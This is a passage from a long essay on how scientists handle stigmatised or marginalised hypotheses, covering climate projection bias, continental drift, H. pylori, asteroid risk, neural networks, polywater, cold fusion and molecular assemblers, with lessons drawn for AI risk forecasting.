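Some of Hansen's projections were too high and others too low. The middle scenario in his 1988 paper, which he thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%, partly because its forcing grew 27% faster than in reality. After adjusting for forcing, the model's response was about 21% too large (1.54/1.27), which is small enough to be consistent with observations. One scenario from the 1981 paper that the Department of Energy had criticised received the highest accuracy score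 of all, although its forcing was also wrong, so some of its success was luck. Another scenario from that paper predicted too little warming.

These results count against the claim that climate scientists in general understated the problem. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, objected to a newspaper article that made this claim, writing in comments published by Science Feedback that the field had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. But Hausfather and colleagues checked only temperature projections, which Brysse and colleagues had also found to be roughly on target after 1990. The strongest evidence of underestimation concerns sea level and ice, where models were poor and committees had to decide what to include. A preference for undramatic conclusions might influence such decisions more than it influences a number that a computer calculates.

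More recently, some models have projected too much warming. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that in 18% of the latest generation of models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 5°C. A review of several kinds of evidence had put the likely warming at 2.6 to 4.1°C. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average of these models shows warming about 25% faster than observed since 1970.

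The modelling teams evidently did not suppress their alarming results. The IPCC gave the hottest models less weight in its 2021 report, which reduced projected warming by 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the scenario. It had evidence for this correction, which counts against least drama as the explanation. The hottest models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, urged other researchers to make a similar adjustment, because many studies of floods, crops and disease still used the simple average of the models, which would exaggerate the likely damage. Carbon Brief still recommended the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, since the chance of such high climate sensitivity remains above 5%.

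A 2026 study by Galiani and colleagues, quoted in an opinion column in The Spectator Australia, used language models to compare the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers and with newspaper coverage. At each step the text moved towards the more severe end of the evidence, mainly by emphasising larger impacts within the accepted ranges. This is the opposite of what Brysse and colleagues would expect from a document that scientists and governments jointly agree on. However, Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with their sources and not with later events, so the ranges themselves could still be too low.

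### What it takes to measure a bias

Hausfather and colleagues could look for a bias because modellers had repeatedly published numerical projections for particular years and other people had kept measuring the temperature. If fear of alarmism had lowered the projections, most of the misses should have been too low. Of the seven misses, four were too high and three too low. The seven include all three scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model, and without those, two were too high and two too low. A sample this small could still hide a modest bias.

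No similar check is possible for how much attention scientists give to 4°C of warming, because nobody can observe the correct amount. The IPCC declined to give a figure for rapid ice loss in 2007, so there is no figure to score. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way either. Some forecasts of AI's abilities have been scored, but they rarely separate the equivalent of forcing, such as how much companies spend on computing, from the equivalent of response, such as what that computing achieves. It is therefore usually unclear which of the two a forecaster misjudged.

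Even if forecasts were consistently too low, we could not tell why from the forecasts alone. To find out, the IPCC could ask each author for confidential estimates before drafting begins, then compare them with the published range and eventually with the outcome. If the confidential estimates were higher than the published ones, the authors would have softened their views or given way to colleagues. If both proved too low, the likelier causes would be missing physics or a sincere distrust of dramatic results. Organisers of expert reports on AI could do the same for any capability that can be measured later.

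## Marginalised hypotheses that were later accepted

Specialists have sometimes kept a whole idea at the margins for years before accepting it, as with continental drift, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, the danger from asteroids, and neural networks. These cases differ from climate science, where most scientists accepted that the planet was warming and disagreed about how strongly to say so. Because all four ideas succeeded, they cannot show how often a shunned idea turns out to be right. But each case is documented well enough to examine how much opponents relied on the evidence they had and how much on the idea's bad reputation.

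| Idea | Early statement | Wide acceptance | What changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move | 1912 | 1966–68 | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor |
| Bacteria cause most peptic ulcers | 1983 | 1994 | Trials in which antibiotics stopped ulcers returning |
| Asteroids threaten civilisation | 1941 | 1990s | The theory of the dinosaurs' extinction, then a comet striking Jupiter |
| Neural networks can learn difficult tasks | Late 1950s | From 2012 | An image-recognition contest |

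How long a hypothesis took to be accepted depends on where one starts counting. Doctors accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers 11 years after Barry Marshall's first conference submission, but 36 years after 1958, when a Greek doctor was already treating ulcers with antibiotics.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Their edges fit together, and distant continents share fossils and rock formations. Traces of past climates also make sense if land has moved between climate zones.

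The older theory, that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, was already failing. It held that the shrinking wrinkled the surface into mountains, and that fossils match across oceans because the land that once joined the continents had collapsed. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, gives three reasons why geologists gave it up. Rock layers in the Alps and the Appalachians had folded so tightly that the Earth would have had to shrink by an impossible amount. Physicists had discovered that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, so they could not sink and become sea floor.

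Textbooks usually say that geologists rejected continental drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* repeats this explanation before giving Oreskes's objection. Oreskes, a historian who also co-wrote the study of "least drama" in climate science, calls the explanation false. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slid downhill under gravity. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer beneath them. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow convection currents in that layer carried the continents like a conveyor belt, which is close to the modern explanation. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause, but American opposition continued.

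One American objection to continental drift rested on good data. The geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie had assumed that mountains stand high because their rock is lighter, not because the crust beneath them is thicker, and used this assumption to predict the pull of gravity across the United States very precisely. Their success confirmed that the crust floats, but American geologists also took it as proof of the assumption about lighter rock. Drift seemed to contradict that assumption, because moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places.

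Other objections were about what counts as science. American geologists believed that a good researcher weighs several hypotheses at once and stays close to the observations. Wegener seemed to have started with one grand theory and then looked for support, and his opponents called the theory "unscientific", as Oreskes (1999) recounts in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*. The geologists also relied on the present to interpret the past, for example by taking tropical fossils as a sign of tropical latitudes, and moving continents would make such inferences unsafe. These worries about method were sincere, but using them to dismiss Wegener was also boundary-work, because a scientist can reach a true conclusion by a method that colleagues dislike.

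European geologists saw the same evidence and were more receptive to continental drift, so the evidence alone cannot explain the Americans' hostility. Historians disagree about the cause. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, contrasts Oreskes's account of differing scientific standards with a blunter explanation, "American chauvinism and recalcitrance". Wegener also met resistance in Europe. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, ridicule kept him from a chair at any German university, and he finally became a professor in Austria in 1924.

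Many speakers were sarcastic about Wegener at a 1926 symposium in New York, organised by the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Popular accounts emphasise this meeting, but Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, thinks it mattered little. Americans had already discussed continental drift extensively, and a 1928 volume that purported to contain the symposium's papers did far more damage. Newman attributes the final, contemptuous rejection of drift to a concerted effort by a few people, and denies that their papers justified rejecting every form of it. If Newman is right, a small group made opposition look more settled than the arguments warranted.

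Americans also held a rival idea to a lower standard than continental drift. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the matching fossils by proposing that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, yet many geologists accepted them. This double standard is the best sign that geologists weren't judging drift on evidence alone. When the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a comprehensive case for drift in 1937, it had little effect in North America.

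British geophysicists reopened the question in the 1950s when they found that ancient rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. At first they thought the poles had wandered, but comparisons between India and Australia pointed to moving continents. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and argued that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Lawrence Morley, and independently Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so spreading rock should record the reversals as parallel stripes. By 1966 researchers had found the stripes in data funded by the US Navy, and within two years others had used them to develop the theory of plate tectonics.

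Alfred Wegener died in 1930, before continental drift was accepted. It was reasonable to doubt drift in 1926, but unreasonable to treat it as beneath discussion. With a kinder reception, more people might have researched it in the decades before its acceptance. This would not have produced proof in the 1920s, because the decisive measurements came from ocean surveys after the Second World War.

### *Helicobacter pylori* and ulcers

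People often say that the doctors who linked bacteria to ulcers were persecuted. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample of stomach tissue, although most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and the next year they examined 100 patients. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in an Australian medical journal, reports that the bacteria were present in every patient with an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach, and in 80% of those with a stomach ulcer.

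In January 1983 Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's meeting. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that the society accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his. Many specialists thought the idea that bacteria cause ulcers was preposterous. In 1984, according to Good Morning America (2009), Marshall, aged 33 and frustrated by the response, swallowed the bacteria and soon developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

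The rest of the record looks less like persecution. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published Marshall and Warren's findings in 1983 and 1984. Bacteriologists quickly accepted that a new species lived in the stomach. Gastroenterologists had good reasons for taking longer to accept that it caused ulcers. The physician Kimball Atwood points out in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* that drugs which reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo. Marshall and Warren had found only a correlation, and most people who carry the bacteria never get an ulcer. Marshall's experiment on himself produced gastritis, not an ulcer. But ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which was a known weakness of the acid theory.

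If bacteria caused the ulcers, killing them should stop the ulcers returning. Between 1985 and 1987, Marshall and colleagues tested this by giving 100 infected patients different combinations of an acid-reducing drug, bismuth, an antibiotic and a placebo. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who did not. This comparison was not conclusive, because it grouped patients by whether the bacteria had been cleared rather than by their randomly assigned treatment. Critics added that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, and that it darkens the stools, so patients would have known what they were taking. In 1993, an Austrian team answered these objections with a trial that left bismuth out. Ulcers returned in 85% of the patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics.

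In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Most of the eleven-year delay was normal testing, as researchers had to find drugs that worked, enrol patients, wait at least a year for relapses and answer objections. Thagard describes one cancer researcher who called Marshall's claims "totally crazy" but thought them worth disproving, and ended up concluding that the bacterium was a major factor in stomach cancer. Ridicule does little harm when the person who scoffs goes on to test the claim. Prejudice may have played a larger part in the United States, which, according to Vanderbilt University, was particularly slow to accept the theory.

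Researchers had also given up on the bacterial theory of ulcers once before. A common account blames the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, whose 1954 study of 1,180 people found no bacteria because his method was unsuitable for detecting them. Kevin Zollman used this as a real-life example of scientists agreeing too soon, which his simulations suggest can happen. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and one advised surgeons to remove infected teeth and tonsils. Other researchers could not reproduce their results. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced acid seemed to help, including an operation to cut the nerve that controls its release. On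 this account, doctors dropped a correct idea mainly because the evidence for it was poor.

They also lacked the tools to do better. Flexible endoscopes, which let doctors look into a living patient's stomach and take samples, became standard only in the 1970s (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria II*). Even then, Warren and Marshall needed luck. Laboratory staff threw away the first 34 cultures after two days without growth, and the 35th succeeded because nobody disturbed it over the Easter holiday.

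John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, is a better example of someone who suffered from a bad reputation. By 1958 he had concluded that ulcers were infectious, and he developed a pill containing three antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he proposed that professors at a state hospital treat 50 patients with his pill and 50 with the usual drugs. He wrote that he could understand why they wouldn't approve the pill, but not why they wouldn't test it. They still refused, and in 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him for distributing an unapproved medicine and advertising his method. He died in 1980, before the infectious explanation was accepted.

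Lykoudis probably cured people, but his evidence resembled a quack's. He relied on testimonials, sold his own remedy and could not name the microbe responsible. Atwood thinks officials treated him unfairly, though most of what is known about him comes from sympathetic biographers. The refusal to license his pill was a judgement on the evidence, but he was also refused a cheap comparison of 100 patients. That second refusal fits Price's reputation trap because it ensured that the evidence stayed poor.

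Ulcers were common enough for delay to harm many people. According to a history on a PLOS blog, perhaps 10% of people in developed countries had them, a tenth of those had surgery, and about 5 in every 100,000 people were dying of them. If that is an annual rate, a country of 50 million lost about 2,500 people a year. Antibiotics would not have saved them all, since aspirin and similar drugs also cause ulcers, and even doctors eager to adopt the treatment would have needed several years of trials. If Lykoudis's treatment worked as well as he said, the delay from 1958 to 1983 could have done much more harm than the delay after Marshall spoke up.

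### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

An asteroid impact is the closest match to AI risk. It too would be a catastrophe without precedent in recorded history, and many people first encountered the idea in fiction. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998), written by an astronomer who took part in the events, puts the chance that an object more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth at about 1 in 1,000 per century. Objects only slightly larger could threaten civilisation. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson described the danger in 1941, and other eminent scientists did so over the next two decades, but almost nobody pursued the subject. In the 1970s it appeared mainly in novels, such as Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*, and in the film *Meteor*.

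Researchers called the usual reaction to the threat from near-Earth objects "the giggle factor". The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, who headed NASA's programme on these objects, as saying "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" Yeomans thought people laughed because they had never seen such an object, so some of the laughter was sincere disbelief.

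In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues reported that rocks from the time when the dinosaurs died out contained a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction. The next summer NASA held a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on whether a smaller impact could endanger people now. The participants drafted a 90-page report, but NASA never released it.

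Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the workshop's chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, never finished the report because he had taken on too much work. The missing report could be mistaken for evidence of suppression, and some people suspected that NASA was nervous about the proposal to deflect asteroids with nuclear weapons. Examples of stigma collected from incomplete records probably include some cases where someone just missed a deadline.

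Chapman was more clearly excluded in 1988, when he and the astronomer David Morrison submitted a summary on the present danger to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but no talk. The asteroid theory of extinction was not yet widely accepted, and its supporters may not have wanted it associated with an even stranger subject. This would be an example of what Goffman called courtesy stigma, which spreads by association. *Science* later declined to send the pair's paper to reviewers, for reasons they found unsatisfactory. This is weaker evidence than the conference's response, because leading journals reject many papers without review. *Nature* published the paper in 1994.

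Supporters of research on the asteroid threat also gave critics good reasons for suspicion. In 1992 weapons scientists and astronomers met at Los Alamos to discuss how to stop an asteroid. Edward Teller, a champion of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, was prominent there. Many of the plans relied on an analysis by his protégé Lowell Wood, who argued that small, frequent asteroids were very dangerous. Chapman objected that these burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The organisers had kept reporters out, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Critics suspected that the weapons scientists needed a new enemy and that the astronomers wanted telescopes. *Nature*'s editors later had a similar suspicion that AI companies gained from talk of doomsday. The critics of asteroid research were right to distrust Wood's figures,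 but the motives they suspected had no bearing on how many large asteroids there were.

Congress had asked NASA in 1990 to study the problem. A committee under Morrison proposed six telescopes, costing $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA sent Congress a brief, watered-down version and issued no press release. Chapman blames the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller's plans, but also says that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, thought the search would compete for money with the basic research he preferred.

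Then, in July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. The collision provided little new evidence about the danger to the Earth, because Jupiter is hit this way at least a thousand times as often. Astronomers already had solid estimates of that danger by 1990, similar to those made decades earlier. But now people had watched an impact happen. Before the last fragment struck, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

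Asteroid searches did not get much money as soon as the subject became respectable. In 1995 a committee under Shoemaker proposed a ten-year search for about $60 million, and NASA advised against starting it because budgets were tight. In early 1998 it was still spending less than $2 million a year on searches. It promised to roughly double that amount later in the year, after astronomers had briefly and wrongly suggested that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, reached cinemas around the same time. By September 2004, according to Morrison (2004), the search had found more than half of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre.

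Fiction may have helped the subject as much as it hurt it. Chapman thought *Armageddon* was preposterous in almost every respect, but he credited the two films with starting to make people take the hazard more seriously. The search, called the Spaceguard Survey, took its name from Clarke's novel.

No large asteroid struck while NASA hesitated, so nobody died because of the delay. At Chapman's rate, the chance of an impact by an object wider than a kilometre in the 17 years from Snowmass to 1998 was about 1 in 6,000. The good outcome is therefore almost no evidence about whether waiting was wise. Chapman thought a search was worth the money but that many other hazards deserved more urgent attention. He could make that comparison because astronomers can count craters and asteroids and work out a probability that sceptics can check. People who worry about AI have no similar count from which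 to calculate the risk.

### Neural networks

The fourth case comes from AI research itself. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of each connection. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, which learned to sort patterns into categories. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do.

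The simplest example is "exclusive or", a rule that should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a single unit multiplies the inputs by weights a and b and outputs 1 only if the total exceeds a threshold t. The rule then requires four things:

- Both inputs 0 must give 0, so t is at least 0.
- The first input alone must give 1, so a is greater than t.
- The second input alone must give 1, so b is greater than t.
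- Both inputs together must give 0, so a + b is no greater than t.

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work. Adding a layer of units between input and output solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and the output unit can subtract the second unit's output from the first's.

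Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they did not cover every network with extra layers. For the networks left out, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension would be "sterile". Researchers in 1969 also had no widely known, practical way to train such networks. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that they would work, though nobody had shown that they must fail.

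Many people in AI came to remember Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as having shown that progress with neural networks was not possible and that AI had to abandon the approach. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) calls this account the "official history". Olazaran argues that it prevailed because a rival approach, symbolic AI, which programs machines with explicit rules and symbols, was establishing itself as the legitimate way to do AI, with its own authorities and its own system for allocating money. Researchers who knew the area could still interpret the results in different ways. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

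The mathematics in *Perceptrons* was sound, but the winners of a contest for authority and funding gave it a broader meaning than it had, which resembles what Gieryn called monopolization. Papert rejected the role of villain, writing in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* that the standard history had cast him in a romantic story with "fairytale resonances". But he admitted in the same essay that there had been some hostility behind the book, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting money and effort.

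Funding for neural networks in the United States was poor for more than a decade after the book, but stigma was not the only obstacle. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that early neural networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon, because they use many connections at once, while ordinary programs reuse a small processor. This is a good reason to doubt that large networks could have succeeded in the 1970s, but a weaker reason for neglecting the theory, which needed little hardware.

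In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Interest in neural networks surged, then faded again in the 1990s as other methods did as well or better on the small datasets then available.

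The change came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to identify what photographs show. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Their network missed the right answer for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures using two graphics processors designed for video games. Neither the pictures nor the processors existed in 1969, so it would be wrong to blame Minsky and Papert for the whole 43-year delay. More researchers and money might have brought the change forward by some years, but nobody can say how many. Whether that would have been good depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

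The exclusion may also have harmed the field's forecasts. A researcher who was taught as a student that neural networks were a dead end would sincerely have expected slower progress than one who thought they only needed more data and faster machines. This may partly explain why deep learning surprised so many of Bart Selman's colleagues.

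## Marginalised hypotheses that stayed rejected, and what separates the two groups

Scientists eventually accepted continental drift, the bacterial cause of ulcers, the asteroid threat and neural networks, but many other shunned ideas are still rejected. Polywater, cold fusion and self-copying molecular machines are three well-documented examples. Chemists took polywater seriously until they found that impurities explained its properties, and physicists turned against cold fusion within weeks. Scientists have rejected self-copying molecular machines on argument alone, since nobody has built one to test.

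### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a researcher in Kostroma, Russia, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found that some of the liquid was denser than ordinary water. Boris Deryagin, who directed a leading institute in Moscow, gradually took over the work. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) reports that Deryagin's team measured a freezing point of −40°C and a boiling point near 200°C. He came to believe the liquid was the most stable form of water.

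Hardly anyone was interested when Deryagin described the liquid at a conference in England in 1966, except Brian Pethica, who ran a Unilever laboratory in Cheshire. His team followed Deryagin's directions and three years later confirmed several of the strange properties in *Nature*. They guessed that silicates were leaching out of the glass, but doubted this because Deryagin had also used quartz tubes, which seemed unlikely to leach. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an American expert on identifying chemicals by their spectra, reported in *Science* that the liquid matched no known substance. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, his team had compared its spectrum with 100,000 others. They proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, which they called polywater.

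The US military did not want to fall behind the Soviet Union. In 1969 the Office of Naval Research held a symposium on polywater and reportedly invited only Americans (Slate, 2013). That October the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in *Nature* that polywater was "the most dangerous material on earth", since a more stable form of water might convert ordinary water on contact. Sceptics used the same premise to argue that polywater did not exist. Water and quartz have been in contact for billions of years, so if polywater could form and spread like this, it should have replaced the oceans long ago.

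At a meeting in Pennsylvania in April 1970, Lippincott admitted he was having trouble repeating his results. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs reported that his samples were full of sodium, potassium and chloride. He later wrung sweat from his T-shirt after a handball game and found that its spectrum matched polywater's. According to London South Bank University, sweat probably does not explain the original samples, some of which contained only silica dissolved from the quartz. Chemists had taken years to find the impurities because they often had less than a millionth of a gram to analyse. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* estimated that all the polywater in the world would hardly fill a vodka glass. Deryagin conceded in 1973.

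The polywater episode lasted about four years, from the Unilever paper to Deryagin's concession. It took millions of dollars and several years of work, some of which a stricter field might have avoided. But because respected laboratories had tried hard to make it work, their failure was convincing, and few people now suspect that the establishment buried a discovery.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah, partly because they feared that a competitor at a nearby university would publish first. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Their palladium electrode absorbed the deuterium and, they said, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing, which normally requires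 temperatures of many millions of degrees.

Physicists had a strong reason to disbelieve the two chemists. About half of ordinary fusions between deuterium nuclei release a neutron, so a cell producing one watt of fusion heat should emit nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Anyone who stood beside it for a few hours would probably die, yet the chemists were in good health. Their claim therefore required a new kind of nuclear reaction as well as a new way to start one. The missing radiation still counts against their claim, and Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) argues that the absence of gamma rays alone puts cold fusion in strong doubt.

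Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, give a detailed history of cold fusion that favours the field, in which two of them work. On 1 May 1989, at a meeting of the American Physical Society, the Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis pointed out that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the temperature readings, that the palladium might have been storing chemical energy, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few control experiments. Many other laboratories had tried the experiment and found nothing.

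Messinger and colleagues object that most of these attempts were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had left essential details out of their paper. The two chemists also said that only 10 to 20% of their electrodes produced extra heat, while a well-known attempt at MIT tested just one. If those figures were right, a test of one electrode would find nothing 80 to 90% of the time. A laboratory would have to test 14 to 29 electrodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once.

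That is a fair criticism of the MIT test, but measurement errors would also produce occasional apparent heat. An expert panel convened by the US Department of Energy noted in November 1989 that believers could dismiss any negative result by saying the cell had failed for unknown reasons. Labinger and Weininger, in *Controversy in Chemistry*, compare cold fusion with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things, and ask how a scientific community can prove a negative. In practice it seldom can. Scientists stop looking when success seems too unlikely to justify the effort, and they reached that point very quickly with cold fusion.

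The panel itself was sympathetic to modest support for careful cold fusion experiments, though it opposed special funding and new research centres. Messinger and colleagues complain that it asked whether there was convincing evidence for cold fusion, when the potential benefits were so large that it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it. A funder who applied that standard could hardly ever reject a proposal that promised unlimited energy.

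### How cold fusion left respectable science

Gieryn called his chapter on the episode "The (Cold) Fusion of Science, Mass Media, and Politics", and critics drew boundaries between those three. Fleischmann and Pons had announced their result to reporters, and their university had asked Congress for $25 million. According to the historian Melinda Baldwin, whom Messinger and colleagues quote, *Nature*'s editors presented the dispute as one between careful, peer-reviewed science and sloppy science done for patents and publicity. That description was largely accurate, but the way Fleischmann and Pons announced their result had no effect on how much heat their cells produced.

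Some of the ridicule was deliberate. In March 1990 David Lindley, an associate editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery, even a little unqualified vituperation" would have ended interest in cold fusion sooner. He admired the confidence with which Lord Kelvin had dismissed geologists' estimates of the Earth's age and Rutherford had dismissed atomic power, though both were wrong. Lindley openly recommended mockery as a way of policing science, whereas AI researchers who recall being mocked usually have to infer what their colleagues intended.

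The Caltech physicist David Goodstein wrote in 1994 that cold fusion escaped normal criticism because refereed journals almost never published work on it. He added that researchers in the field avoided criticising one another because they did not want to help their enemies, and that "crackpots flourish" in such conditions. Exclusion had thus made the field worse, which then justified further exclusion.

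Scientists who took cold fusion seriously got little protection from their reputations. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, tried to publish a possible mechanism for it and resigned from the American Physical Society over what he considered the reviewers' contempt. In 2009 Rob Duncan, a physicist who had examined an Israeli experiment for the television programme *60 Minutes*, said on air that the extra heat seemed real. A prominent professor phoned him in anger and refused to go through the data.

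Yet when the Department of Energy asked 18 expert reviewers in 2004 whether there was evidence of nuclear reactions at such low energies, a third were at least somewhat convinced. They had read a survey written by supporters of cold fusion, which may have influenced them. But the split suggests that the subject's reputation was worse among the public than among people who had spent time on it.

### Price's bet and Google's experiments

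Huw Price developed his idea of the reputation trap from this case. In an essay reprinted in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022), he argued that the dismissal had become circular. Scientists ignored new positive results because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience, and they considered it pseudoscience because experiments had failed in 1989. He thought that we would lose little by investigating and could lose a great deal by wrongly ignoring a clean source of energy.

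Price also had catastrophic risks in mind. In 2012, while planning a Cambridge research centre on the subject with the astronomer Martin Rees and others, he said that people saw some of its topics as "a bit flakey". Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. They hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make neglected risks respectable enough to study, and that study would show which ones deserved attention. The founders were therefore trying to counteract a stigma two years before Hawking and Musk warned about AI.

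Price's judgement of cold fusion is a reason not to rely too heavily on his argument. In 2011 an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, and a team of respected physicists reported particles that seemed to travel faster than light. Price bet a friend a dinner that Rossi's claim was the more likely of the two. The friend, a physicist, trusted the respected team, but their result came from a loose cable. Price kept hoping, and wrote in 2015 that fraud or a large error looked increasingly unlikely. Rossi's main backer then refused to pay him $89 million after a year-long test, and by the end of 2017 Price had seen a demonstration and lost confidence. The friend was wrong to rely on the team's credentials, but Price would have done better to rely on Rossi's poor reputation than on the reports that impressed him.

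In the same essay, Price told readers that if they thought him flaky without having studied the evidence, their reaction was a symptom of the trap. He may be right about some of them. But people have to decide what is worth studying, and they can reasonably base that decision on a low opinion of a field that has gone decades without a reliable experiment.

In 2015 Google began funding a better test of cold fusion by about 30 researchers, who worked in secret until 2019. Silicon Republic reported the cost in *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. The researchers' *Nature* paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), explains that they began because the rejection of 1989 might have been premature. They found no evidence of the effect. They had money, modern equipment and no old claims to defend, so they had a good chance of finding a large and robust source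 of heat if the taboo had led scientists to overlook one.

Google's teams struggled to create the conditions that believers consider necessary, and wrote that scepticism was justified but that nobody could yet rule out cold fusion entirely. Messinger and colleagues object that these teams, like those in 1989, lacked a full recipe. But after thirty years, the absence of a recipe that other researchers can follow is evidence against the claim. The Oxford physicist Frank Close told Silicon Republic that cold fusion should be impossible according to well-established science, and that he would withdraw his money from anyone who invested in it.

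Google's involvement still made the subject safer to approach. The European Union awarded nearly €10 million to two projects in 2020, and the US Department of Energy announced $10 million for eight more in 2023. In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the work for Google, and his colleagues fired a beam of deuterium into palladium and used electricity to load the metal with more deuterium. Nature Asia reports that the loading raised the rate of fusion by 15% on average. The device produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input. The fusion was real, but the beam caused it, and Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) said the work was unlikely to lead to a new source of energy. Feldman's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (2026) describes another experiment that also suggested the surrounding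 material affects how deuterium fuses.

The trap that Price described was therefore real, but there is still no good evidence that it kept scientists from finding what Fleischmann and Pons had promised. It may have delayed some modest discoveries about metals and nuclei. Price thinks that scientists have also been too quick to reject the criticism that they dismissed cold fusion too readily. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) mentions that a journal had just rejected a paper he had co-written on attitudes to cold fusion, "as if to prove his point". The rejection is weak evidence for his view, because journals reject most papers.

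### Molecular assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting atoms and molecules in exact positions. They could also build more assemblers. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. Drexler warned that such machines might escape and consume living things as raw material, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

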